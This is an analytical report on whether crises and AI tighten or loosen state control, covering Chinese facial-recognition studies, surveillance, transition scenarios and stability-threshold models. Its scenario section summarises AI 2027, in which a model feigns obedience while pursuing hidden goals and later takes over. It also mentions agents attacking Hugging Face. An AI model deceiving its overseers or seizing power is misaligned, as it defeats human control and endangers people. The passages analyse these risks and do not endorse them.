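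| A revolt succeeds half the time, but people have lost their jobs and would lose only 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 | Extend the vote, at a cost of 25 |
| The elite can afford to pay 10 at once | 40 − 30 = 10 | Pay once, at a cost of 10 |

In the last row, AI has made the elite so rich that it can buy peace with a single payment. The majority gets money but no power, so it has no protection if the elite later stops paying.

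This model therefore predicts that the elite will share power if mass unemployment comes before automated policing, but may never need to if automated policing comes first. The example assumes that repression always works, which is a strong assumption even with good surveillance.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

The best evidence on how AI affects political control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. They identified 28,023 contracts between facial recognition companies and police or other security agencies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

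The researchers first tested whether local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, comparing each prefecture (an area roughly the size of a large county or small province) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations. The average was 1.7 contracts per quarter.

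Unrest and purchases might both rise for some other reason, such as fast economic growth. So Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only differences in unrest that they could predict from local weather on days with unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. Local governments also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new officers had desk jobs. This is an early sign of the automation that worries Davidson and colleagues, though the desk officers could still refuse to cooperate.

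The researchers also tested whether facial recognition reduced later unrest. Places that expect trouble buy more of it, so a simple comparison would make it look useless or even harmful. The researchers instead measured how much unrest increased in weather that tends to bring people out to protest. This effect was about a quarter smaller where security agencies had bought one standard deviation more AI. It was at least half smaller where they had bought similarly more of both AI and cameras, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-security bodies had no significant effect either, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects competent local government.

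The study is careful, but AI was not distributed randomly across places, and the basic estimate of a one-quarter reduction is only weakly significant. Beraja and colleagues say they don't believe AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their count of past contracts doesn't show whether agencies ever switched a system off. The extra buying faded within a few quarters, but if the equipment stayed in use, each local crisis left the police with somewhat more capacity.

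The purchases also helped the industry grow. Companies that won a security contract after unrest produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including products for private customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Security purchases after local unrest in China can therefore help fund products that police in other countries later buy.

Governments abroad seem to buy these products at similar moments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. An earlier version of the paper found no such preference among these governments for American surveillance AI or other advanced Chinese technology.

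The imports coincided with a broader decline in the quality of institutions, but like declared emergencies, they could be a result of that decline as well as a cause.

Older research suggests that surveillance may affect concessions as well as protests. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu found that an earlier Chinese police surveillance program led local governments to spend more on security, arrest more activists, and provide fewer public goods. This fits the invented revolt example, in which an elite that can find its opponents has less reason to buy off everyone else.

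### Where AI control fails

China's largest recent protests took place after the period that *AI-tocracy* covers. In November 2022, people in several cities demonstrated against almost three years of COVID-19 controls, many holding blank sheets of paper. On December 7, the government announced the largest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. One of the world's most advanced surveillance states had dropped a set of emergency controls within weeks of the protests, though the economic cost of the controls had also become hard to bear. The police still detained or pressured some protesters.

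*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) uses this case to argue that AI forces autocrats to choose between two kinds of error. A system that flags people on slight evidence will include many innocent people, who may become angry, while one that requires strong evidence will miss real opponents. Because few people are active dissidents, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100 of a million people are planning a protest and a system is 99 percent accurate. It will flag 99 of the planners and 9,999 other people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged is planning a protest.

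Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case that better AI can't solve this problem. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the system would flag about 100 planners and 100 other people, few enough for a police force to investigate easily. The obstacle is that nobody knows how to predict political behavior that accurately. Identifying a known person in a crowd is much easier, as Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge. A ruler who mainly wants to frighten people may not care much about accuracy.

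People also change their behavior to avoid detection. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or, as in Hong Kong, hide from cameras behind masks and umbrellas. A model trained on last year's protests may then miss this year's. Local officials distort the data too, hiding unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance. Frightened citizens pretend to be loyal, so a ruler can have a lot of data and still not know how unpopular he is.

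Iran's government installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women continued to defy the rules, and the cameras did not prevent the nationwide protests of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Even with AI surveillance, the regime still needed enough people willing to shoot to stay in power.

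These failures don't contradict the Chinese results. Facial recognition seems most useful against small protests, where police can find and punish most participants. It is much less useful when millions share a complaint and each person is fairly safe in the crowd. An emergency measure that hurts nearly everyone, such as a long lockdown, may therefore be hard to sustain even with excellent surveillance. Monitoring a minority is easier to sustain because few people outside that minority have a reason to protest.

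### Could AI help people end an emergency?

Citizens can use some of the same technology. In 2020, the Belarusian activist Andrew Maximov published a video showing how AI could identify masked riot police. The risk of being identified might make officers less willing to beat protesters, but it could also give them more reason to support a regime that protects them from prosecution. Belarus's government survived the protests, so the case is little evidence that such tools can change the outcome. Governments also have advantages, such as access to phone records and the power to arrest someone for using a forbidden app.

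Legislatures and courts may benefit more. A small parliamentary staff could use AI to read thousands of emergency orders and pick out those unrelated to the threat, such as a ban on strikes during a cyberattack. Auditors could examine every search of a surveillance database instead of a small sample. Rozenshtein proposes more technical staff for Congress and an inspector general for AI with technical experts and access to classified systems. He admits that inspectors can become too close to the agencies they oversee, and that politicians who understand a system may still defer to the president. AI tools would be of little use to a parliament that couldn't get the records or didn't want to examine them.

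AI could also shorten crises. It might help engineers find the source of an attack, repair damaged software and restore electricity in two days instead of two weeks. That might strengthen the government's case for acting immediately but weaken its case for keeping its powers for months. A short automatic limit, such as the Cato Institute's proposed 14 days, would also be less likely to expire during a real crisis.

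## What do scenarios of the AI transition assume about crises?

Most scenarios of the AI transition assume that a crisis would tighten state control, though some also consider that the state might collapse. Far more effort tends to go into forecasting the technology than into forecasting what governments would do with it. But the political assumption can determine how a scenario ends. The next danger after an AI disaster may be a government that nobody can remove, if the disaster made governments stronger, or another disaster that nobody is able to stop, if it made them weaker.

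### A balance that AI could upset either way

Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty survives only where state and society are both strong. If the state is too weak to protect people from armed gangs, they call it the absent Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. If it is strong and citizens are unable to organize against it, it can do what it likes, and they call it the despotic Leviathan. The corridor is the space between these two dangers.

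*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect this balance. It defines AGI as AI that matches or beats 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose state and society each have a strength of 6 out of 10, and a country stays in the corridor while the two are within 2 points of each other. If AGI adds 3 points to both, the country stays free and becomes more capable. If it adds 4 to the state and 1 to society, the country becomes despotic, and if it does the reverse, the state can no longer govern.

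The state might gain more because AI makes monitoring cheap. In 2022, Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty intersections, a behavior learned from human drivers. Police rarely punish people for this, but the software made every violation visible to regulators. AI could make human behavior just as visible. Bullock and colleagues also expect agencies to replace many officials with a few central systems. An official can make an exception for someone with missing papers, but under a central system only the few people who control it could do so.

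Society might gain more power than the state if individuals and private groups adopt AGI faster than governments do. People could use it to hide money in complicated financial structures or invent false identities, and insurgents could use it to coordinate. Even if no one intended harm, billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than regulators can follow.

The spread of AGI could trigger either outcome without a declared emergency or even a sudden event. The evidence is mainly historical analogy. The printing press helped rulers keep records and build centralized states. Factories made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which strengthened workers against the elite. These examples make it plausible that a technology can shift the balance, but they don't show which way AGI would shift it.

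One of the paper's own examples suggests caution about the despotic outcome, because AI improved the state's information much more than its actions. Researchers tested an AI model that helped a tax department find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms the model had flagged did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

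A theory that allows both despotism and collapse is hard to refute unless it predicts which is more likely. Bullock and colleagues suggest a test, whether AGI spreads faster inside government or outside it. Researchers could start measuring this now, for example by comparing how many tax inspectors and how many private tax advisers use AI agents.

### When preventing a catastrophe requires surveillance

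Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers a much more sudden danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or gray, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine countries have such bombs.

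The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." This condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes;
- there is no reliable way to solve problems between states when vital interests are at stake;
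- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Ordinary policing would not be enough in such a world. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon like this whatever the punishment. In a hypothetical country of 60 million, that is at least 60 people. If police stopped 95 percent of them, at least three would remain, and each could destroy a city. The state would have to stop practically all of them, which would require watching the whole population.

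Bostrom describes a possible surveillance system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they come in, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. It would give states far more capacity than any has now and leave people almost no privacy.

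A society could drift into such surveillance because it is convenient, or a crisis could push it there. Bostrom thinks that if attackers destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This is a guess about an imaginary event, but most Salvadorans appear to back their country's mass detentions, which lends it some support. However, people's willingness to sacrifice their rights during the pandemic began to fall within months, and Bostrom's system might have to run for as long as the weapon could be made, possibly forever.

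The surveillance state is also his optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. The same invention could therefore greatly tighten state control or destroy the state.

Bostrom's argument about timing is the most relevant to emergency powers. A surveillance system takes years to build, but a government might learn of a danger only hours or days before it needs the system. It could therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He accepts that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism," since a later government could turn it on. But building the system carefully in calm times, especially if several independent institutions had to approve its use, might keep a government from building a worse one in a panic.

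Israel provided a small-scale example of this in 2020, when the Shin Bet used its counterterrorism phone data to track infections. The Supreme Court restricted the program, but the government had already repurposed the system in an emergency much milder than the destruction of a city.

Bostrom deliberately says little about the arguments against mass surveillance and does not claim that his argument outweighs them. He shows what a state would need to do in a vulnerable world but does not address how a frightened government would behave.

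### Governments with less time to decide

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI can replace human researchers, it will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Global research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Governments would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, such as how to control new weapons, even if no single catastrophe occurred.

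To illustrate the problem, the paper replays the century after 1925 at ten times the real speed. At that speed, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the 1962 negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

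Acceleration causes problems because it is uneven. People can't think ten times faster, and institutions keep their old schedules. During the pandemic, for example, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

The same problem would affect legal limits on emergency powers. If technology advanced at ten times today's speed, Britain's 30-day limit on emergency regulations would cover as much technological change as 300 days do now. A government could do much more before it had to make new regulations, and some crises would be over before Parliament finished debating them. Shorter limits would help only if legislators could also decide faster.

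The paper's list of "grand challenges" includes AI-enabled autocracies and a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. It recommends spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties, to prevent power from becoming too concentrated. Kennedy's remark doesn't show that faster crises concentrate power. In 1962, the president and a small group of advisers were already making the decisions. With less time, they might have made worse decisions, but the same people would have made them.

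*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, puts similar ideas into a story. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates most of its own research during an arms race with China, which steals one of the company's models. OpenBrain then builds a more advanced model, Agent-4, that pretends to obey while pursuing other goals. News of the danger leaks to the press, and a joint committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

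*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee continues, and officials come to rely on AI that seems loyal. Once the AI has enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the US government centralizes computing power, merges the leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. The merged project builds a superintelligence that obeys senior officials and OpenBrain executives, giving both groups power over humanity's future.

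Government authority grows in both endings, but in the race ending officials only appear to hold power. In the slowdown ending, executive discretion, state capacity and the scope of state power all increase sharply. People survive only in the slowdown ending, where a small committee gains control of an AI that nobody else can resist. The scenario is therefore a warning about concentrated power as well as disobedient AI.

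*AI 2027* says that it aims for predictive accuracy and does not recommend either of its endings. It says the story was developed by repeatedly asking "what would happen next" and by drawing on trends, war games and comments from experts. This can produce a coherent story, but a chain of plausible steps may still be unlikely as a whole. To use invented numbers, if a story has eight steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 17 percent chance of happening.

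The slowdown ending is also less of a forecast than the race ending. *AI 2027* explains in a note that the slowdown ending was harder to write because its writers were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The story may therefore include the merger of AI projects partly because it helps produce that outcome.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) studies such a merger without assuming that it will happen, and treats a single project under direct government control as an extreme possibility. Even without a disaster, officials might want one as they become more aware of AI's importance for national security, and the Defense Production Act might let them compel companies to take part. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China urged a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

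*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour forecasting workshop. Participants' central estimate was a 34 percent chance that a project led by the US government would build the first system of the kind they were forecasting, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. If such a project did, they thought there was a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. They gave only a 3 percent chance that the government would compel a company to build the system. If they are right, the state is more likely to gain control through contracts and partnerships than through force, and rules limiting emergency powers might never apply.

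The incidents of 2026 are another, imperfect check. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the US government signed a voluntary accord with the companies instead of taking over their projects. But that attack did much less harm than the events in *AI 2027*, and a government that responds mildly to small incidents may still react strongly to a large one.

Some of the same people have since written a more hopeful scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A." One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that it is a recommendation, not a prediction, and assumes that the government will follow the advice. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown," so that superintelligence would take perhaps a decade to develop instead of a year. A decade would give legislatures time to debate, which would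 remove much of the case for letting the executive act alone. But each country would still need the power to inspect AI projects, and the public would need some way to control the inspectors.

### Job losses and political stability

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed strategy, modeled on nuclear deterrence, in which rival countries threaten to sabotage any project that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence. Its proponents also consider political stability at home necessary for a country to stay competitive. They see three threats to that stability: false information that leads people to bad collective decisions, heavy censorship that destroys trust, and automation that replaces workers faster than they can retrain.

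The paper's discussion of political stability compares the AI transition to the Industrial Revolution, which took decades and still seems to have caused considerable disruption. This is a reason to expect unrest, but it doesn't show whether a government would respond with curfews, benefits or a wider right to vote. Most of the discussion is about how to avoid unrest, and it leaves the effect on state control open.

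The government could tax AI services and give people rebates, but a later government could stop paying. Elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's model face the same problem when they promise payments to the poor. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, therefore suggests giving every citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. Citizens could then withhold computing power much as workers can now withhold their labor.

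The key would probably protect people less than the vote does. A striking worker controls her own labor, but the computers would sit in a data center that someone else owns and guards. A government willing to cancel payments might also be willing to disable the keys. The promise would be believable only if people still had courts, elections or some other way to punish a government that broke it.

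The deterrence part of the strategy could also create emergencies. The threatened sabotage ranges from hacking to physical attacks on data centers and power plants. If a foreign attack left a city without electricity, the government could use its existing disaster powers, whatever it thought about AI.

### Turbulence in a causal diagram

The EA Crux Project's *AI Transition Model*, on its Longterm Wiki, is a diagram rather than a narrative. It lists turbulence among its root factors and claims that turbulent periods often make emergency measures permanent. The model is a useful example of breaking a large question into parts, but an arrow from turbulence to permanent controls is not evidence that turbulence causes them.

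Someone building such a model chooses the factors and decides which affect which. Here, "turbulence" could include mass unemployment, a war or a week without banking, which give a government different reasons and opportunities to restrict people. The arrows also don't show how large an effect is or how long it lasts.

Readers can take "often" to mean very different things. One might think 30 percent of turbulent periods leave permanent measures behind, and another 80 percent. Over three independent periods, the first reader would expect a 66 percent chance that at least one leaves permanent measures, and the second a 99 percent chance. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. France kept parts of its emergency powers after 2017, while Britain and Germany closed their pandemic tracing apps.

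Emergency measures can also cause turbulence, as China's lockdowns did in 2022, and a leader who wants more power may create both the turbulence and the measures. A model that includes only the effect of turbulence on emergency measures would leave out these possibilities.

### Comparing the assumptions

The table gives the main direction each scenario or model assumes and the support for it.

| Scenario or model | What sets off the crisis | Assumed effect on state control | Main support |
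|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | AGI spreads unevenly between state and society | Either | Historical analogies |
| Bostrom | A weapon of mass destruction that anyone can make | Tighter, unless order collapses | Thought experiments and nuclear history |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Too many urgent decisions | Tighter, as a risk | Growth trends and a thought experiment |
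| *AI 2027* | An arms race and a disobedient AI | Tighter, until AI takes over in one ending | The authors' forecasts and war games |
| MAIM on political stability | Job losses and loss of trust | Unstated | Comparison with the Industrial Revolution |
| *AI Transition Model* | Turbulence | Tighter | A general claim about turbulent periods |

Many people who write about advanced AI read each other's work and share a worry about concentrated power. Their scenarios are therefore not independent, and the number of rows marked "tighter" is not evidence that crises tighten control. Cross-country studies of storms, droughts and declared emergencies are better evidence, and their results are mixed.

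The assumption most in need of support is that a government that wants more control can get it. In *AI 2027*, the slowdown works only because the state can take charge of the country's most advanced companies while they are racing a foreign rival. Albania's 1997 state of emergency failed because soldiers and police deserted. AI might prevent such a collapse by replacing soldiers and police, but that can't be assumed in a scenario set early in the transition.

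The scenarios also mostly leave out the possibility that citizens could loosen state control by using a crisis to win a share of power, as British workers did in 1867. When the state weakens in these scenarios, the result is usually disorder. The omission would be reasonable if automated policing arrived before mass unemployment, since rulers might then not need to bargain, but nobody knows which will come first.

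## Should a transition model tie freedom to a stability threshold?

A transition model probably should not assume by default that freedom falls whenever political stability drops below a fixed level, because there is little evidence for such a general rule. Politics does sometimes change abruptly in a crisis, and a model can include particular tipping points.

Suppose a modeler scores stability and freedom from 0 to 100 and subtracts 5 points of freedom for every year in which stability is under 40 (all invented numbers). She is assuming that instability reduces freedom, that the effect starts suddenly at 40, and that 40 is the right threshold for both Denmark and Chad. She also has to decide whether all of the lost freedom returns when stability recovers or only part of it, which would build a ratchet into her model.

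### What existing models do

International Futures, a computer model of long-term global change at the University of Denver, forecasts conflict, democracy and freedom together. According to *IFs Governance and Socio-Cultural Model Documentation* (Hughes and Solórzano, 2014), a country's democracy score depends on its past score, the share of young adults in its population, the status of women and its reliance on energy exports. Its freedom score depends on income and education. Internal war affects neither score directly. Users can switch on a link from war to economic freedom, but the model treats economic freedom as a measure of how effective a government is.

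In the model, politics affects war more than war affects politics. The risk of war is highest for countries near the middle of the democracy scale, and users of the model can lower it by adding mass repression. The model does contain some cut-offs. For example, recessions and large numbers of young adults have much less effect on the risk of war in countries with incomes above $18,000 per person. Hughes and Solórzano introduced this cut-off while adjusting the model to fit history.

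The model still explained only 19 percent of the variation in conflict across regions and years when it was run from 1960 to 2010 without correction along the way. Adding repression, as in the Soviet bloc, and foreign interventions, such as the American war in Southeast Asia, raised the figure to 61 percent. But these additions were made after it was clear where the model had gone wrong, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model could have forecast those conflicts.

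The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, built a model specifically for forecasting. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, took 117 outbreaks of instability and matched each with three stable countries from the same region and year. They then looked for differences that were already visible two years before the outbreak. Four factors were enough to classify just over 80 percent of cases correctly:

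- the type of regime;
- infant mortality;
- armed conflict in at least four neighboring countries;
- state discrimination against a minority.

Regime type was the model's best predictor of instability. The odds of instability were about 37 times as high in partial democracies with bitter factional politics as in full autocracies, but did not differ significantly between full democracies and full autocracies. A threshold rule would reverse the direction of prediction, using instability to predict changes in freedom.

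The Task Force model also has a cut-off, above which it predicts an outbreak. Goldstone and colleagues set it where the model was about equally accurate for stable and unstable countries. That is a fair way to compare models, but it doesn't mean anything changes inside a country when its risk crosses the cut-off.

The researchers also tested the model on 1995 to 2004, estimating its coefficients for each forecast only from earlier data. Of the 21 outbreaks in those years, 18 occurred in the fifth of countries with the highest predicted risk. But that fifth also produced 233 false alarms, counting each country once per year, so only about 7 in 100 warnings were followed by an outbreak two years later. Some of the other warnings were early rather than wrong, since the researchers estimate that almost half of the countries that entered the top tenth had an outbreak within five years. Still,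 a modeler who reduced freedom in every high-risk country would mostly reduce it where no outbreak followed two years later.

The test was also less independent than it looks, because the researchers had chosen the four factors using data through 2003. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked in the same decade as the test and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, only partly explain the decline.

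Expert judgment has problems too. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, notes that country experts tend to predict too much stability because they focus on the kinds of trouble a country has had before. Anyone estimating a country's stability during the AI transition could make the same mistake.

Peter Turchin's Political Stress Indicator measures pressures that build up over decades. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, calculate it by multiplying three terms:

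political stress = mass mobilization potential × elite mobilization potential × state fiscal distress

Mass mobilization potential rises when wages fall relative to GDP per person, when more people live in cities, and when people in their twenties make up more of the population. Elite mobilization potential rises when more members of the elite compete for the available income and government jobs. State fiscal distress is the national debt relative to GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The index is the product of these three terms, so a 26 percent rise in each doubles it. It rises smoothly and has no threshold.

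In 2010, Turchin forecast that instability would grow in the United States and Western Europe over the next decade, even though unrest in major Western countries had been declining for decades. He was right about the direction. The yearly number of anti-government demonstrations and riots in the United States rose about tenfold after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern.

However, this is Turchin's assessment of his own forecast, and a forecast of "growing instability" is easier to get right than a numerical one. Peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots in the United States by five to one, and peaceful demonstrations alone do not make a country politically unstable. France, Italy and Spain had similar increases at the same time, which could reflect shared pressures or a single event that affected them all, such as the 2008 financial crisis. The index also leaves out triggers and foreign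 influences, and it doesn't forecast whether a government under stress will respond with repression or reform.

### Evidence of a threshold in democracy

There is better evidence for a threshold in how democracy affects repression. In *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, Davenport and Armstrong (2004) studied 1976 to 1996 using methods that don't assume a straight-line relationship. They found that human rights violations fell roughly in proportion to increases in democracy, but only above a certain level of democracy; below it, more democracy made no difference.

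The location of the threshold is less certain. Many researchers count a country as democratic if its Polity score is at least 6 out of 10. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues, 2005) compared countries' institutions with their rights records five years later, using data from 1976 to 2001. It found that only countries with the highest levels of democracy had better records, so reaching a score of 6 was not enough. Competition between several parties seemed to matter most, but it helped reliably only when other reforms, such as limits on the executive, were already in place.

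These studies describe past patterns and don't test forecasts. Their threshold is a level of democracy, not stability. They suggest that a country whose Polity score falls from 10 to 7 may lose more protection against torture than one whose score falls from −3 to −6, but they don't show whether instability would cause either fall.

Research on torture comes closer to supporting a stability threshold. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* reports that democratic institutions stop limiting torture when a government faces violent dissent. This is good evidence of a threshold for one kind of abuse, but it may not apply to freedom in general. Neumayer found no significant change in rights violations in democracies during the emergencies they reported to the UN.

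### One invented shock under four rules

The numbers in this example are invented. Stability falls from 60 to 30, stays there for three years and then returns to 60. The threshold is 40. Freedom starts at 80 in a strong democracy, 55 in a weak one and 25 in an autocracy. The freedom score covers civil liberties only, so a government that can no longer enforce its laws does not automatically gain points.

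- **Rule 1:** Freedom does not depend on stability.
- **Rule 2:** Every country loses 5 points a year while stability is below 40, and regains them all when it recovers.
- **Rule 3:** Every country loses the same amount but regains only half.
- **Rule 4:** The effect depends on the regime. The strong democracy loses 2 points a year and regains them all. The weak democracy loses 6 a year and regains half. Each year, the autocracy has a one-in-five chance of gaining 20 points because the crisis forces it to reform, and otherwise loses 2 points for good.

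The table shows freedom after stability has recovered.

| Rule | Strong democracy (80) | Weak democracy (55) | Autocracy (25) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No link | 80 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| 2. Full return | 80 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| 3. Half returns | 72.5 | 47.5 | 17.5 | −7.5 |
| 4. Depends on regime | 80 | 46 | 32.2 (expected) | −0.6 |

Rules 1 and 2 have the same final scores, but people have less freedom during the crisis under Rule 2. Scores under Rule 2 are lower than under Rule 1 by 5 points in the first year, 10 in the second and 15 in the third. A modeler who compared only the starting and final scores would miss this difference.

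Under Rule 4, the weak democracy loses 18 points and regains 9, so it ends at 55 − 18 + 9 = 46. The autocracy's expected change each year is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 2 = +2.4, or 7.2 over three years, which brings its expected score to 32.2. It has a 51 percent chance of getting no reform and ending at 19, a 38 percent chance of getting one reform and ending at 41, and a 10 percent chance of ending higher. The autocracy is therefore slightly more likely than not to end less free, even though its expected freedom rises.

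The average change under Rule 4 is close to zero, because the autocracy's expected gain nearly cancels the weak democracy's loss. If countries followed Rule 4, a cross-country study might find no clear effect of crises on freedom, and a modeler who used that result would wrongly choose Rule 1 for all three countries.

Rule 3 is similar to the assumption in the *AI Transition Model* that turbulence often makes emergency measures permanent. Each such shock permanently removes 7.5 points of freedom and nothing in the rule adds any, so after 11 shocks even the strong democracy would have no freedom left. Real countries have been through many crises and still gained rights over time, so a model with a ratchet also needs some way for freedom to grow.

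### The case for a threshold

States sometimes reach a tipping point. In Albania in 1997, each soldier who deserted made it safer for others to leave, so a small change in morale could have had a very large effect. Hughes and Solórzano also note that improvements in different parts of governance can reinforce one another, which could tip a country from one equilibrium to another. A decline could also feed on itself. They infer these possibilities from the structure of their model and have not measured them.

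The law has thresholds too. A state of emergency is either in force or not, and declaring one can expand police powers overnight. But a leader decides when to declare it, so one country can be under a state of emergency while another, equally unstable, is not.

A threshold is also simple enough to explain in a sentence, and there is too little data to estimate a complicated relationship. Goldstone and colleagues found that neural networks, which can fit very complicated patterns, forecast instability little better than their simple model did. Replacing the model's categories with continuous measures didn't help either. This is a good reason to avoid unnecessary detail, but not a reason to include a threshold, since a model with no link between stability and freedom is even simpler.

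The tipping-point argument is more persuasive when the threshold belongs to a particular mechanism. If the mechanism is desertion, the model should track soldiers' loyalty and let state capacity collapse when too few of them obey orders. Civil liberties could then change separately.

### The case against a threshold

The most basic objection is that we don't know whether instability raises or lowers freedom. Studies of weather shocks find effects in both directions, and the link between declared emergencies and democratic decline may partly reflect trouble that came before the emergencies. Davenport's *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, a study of 137 countries, found that democracy generally reduced repression but that democratization tended to increase it, especially political restrictions. A crisis that forces a dictator to hold elections could therefore lead to more arrests in the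 short run and fewer in the long run, which a model can't represent if instability always moves freedom in the same direction.

The cut-off is also arbitrary. With a threshold of 40, a country whose stability falls to 41 loses nothing, while one at 39 loses 5 points of freedom a year. No measure of stability is accurate enough to justify treating those countries so differently. A smoother rule could subtract one sixth of a point of freedom a year for each point of stability below 60. It would still subtract 5 points a year at a stability of 30, but about 3.2 at 41 and 3.5 at 39.

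Freedom can also affect stability. In the Task Force model, partial democracies are much less stable than full democracies or full autocracies. Suppose the weak democracy also loses a point of stability for each point of freedom it loses. Under Rule 4, it has lost 18 points of freedom by the end of the third year, so its stability recovers to 42 instead of 60, and a small new shock would push it below the threshold again. But a country that keeps losing freedom may eventually become a stable autocracy, so losing freedom doesn't always lower stability.

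The Task Force counts a fall of six or more points in a country's Polity score within three years as a form of instability. A modeler who measures stability with this data and then subtracts freedom when stability is low may count the same loss of democracy twice without noticing. This would affect many cases, since 44 of the Task Force's 141 episodes consisted only of adverse regime changes. The Task Force's definition also excludes peaceful transitions to democracy, so a modeler who studied freedom only during these episodes would leave out some of the crises that increased it.

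James Vreeland raised a related objection to the Task Force model. He argued that Polity's coders look partly at low-level violence when they decide whether a country's politics is factional, so the model may be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding separate measures of violence and protest. The effect of regime type hardly changed, which is fairly good evidence that regime type was not just a stand-in for unrest. Hughes and Solórzano still warn that measures of factionalism may track conflict itself.

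### Why published estimates don't fit

It is tempting to replace the invented numbers with published ones, but most published estimates answer a different question. The Task Force's finding that factional partial democracies have 37 times the odds of instability is an example. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a full autocracy has a 0.5 percent chance of an outbreak, multiplying its odds by 37 gives a chance of about 16 percent. If the starting chance is 10 percent, the same multiplication gives about 80 percent. (Both starting chances are invented.)

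The modeler can't take the starting chance from the matched sample, because the researchers deliberately made outbreaks a quarter of its cases. In the full data, outbreaks began in only 1.9 percent of country-years. Goldstone and colleagues warn that scores from the matched sample are not estimates of risk, and they re-estimated the model to correct for the sampling before ranking real countries. The figure of 37 is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13.5 to 101. With a starting chance of 0.5 percent, the interval gives a risk of 6 to 34 percent.

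The studies also don't estimate the number of freedom points lost per year with stability below 40. The storm study measured changes in Polity scores, while Lührmann and Rooney estimated how much more often democracies start to decline under an emergency. To convert the storm result, someone would have to decide how much stability a hurricane destroys, which the study didn't measure.

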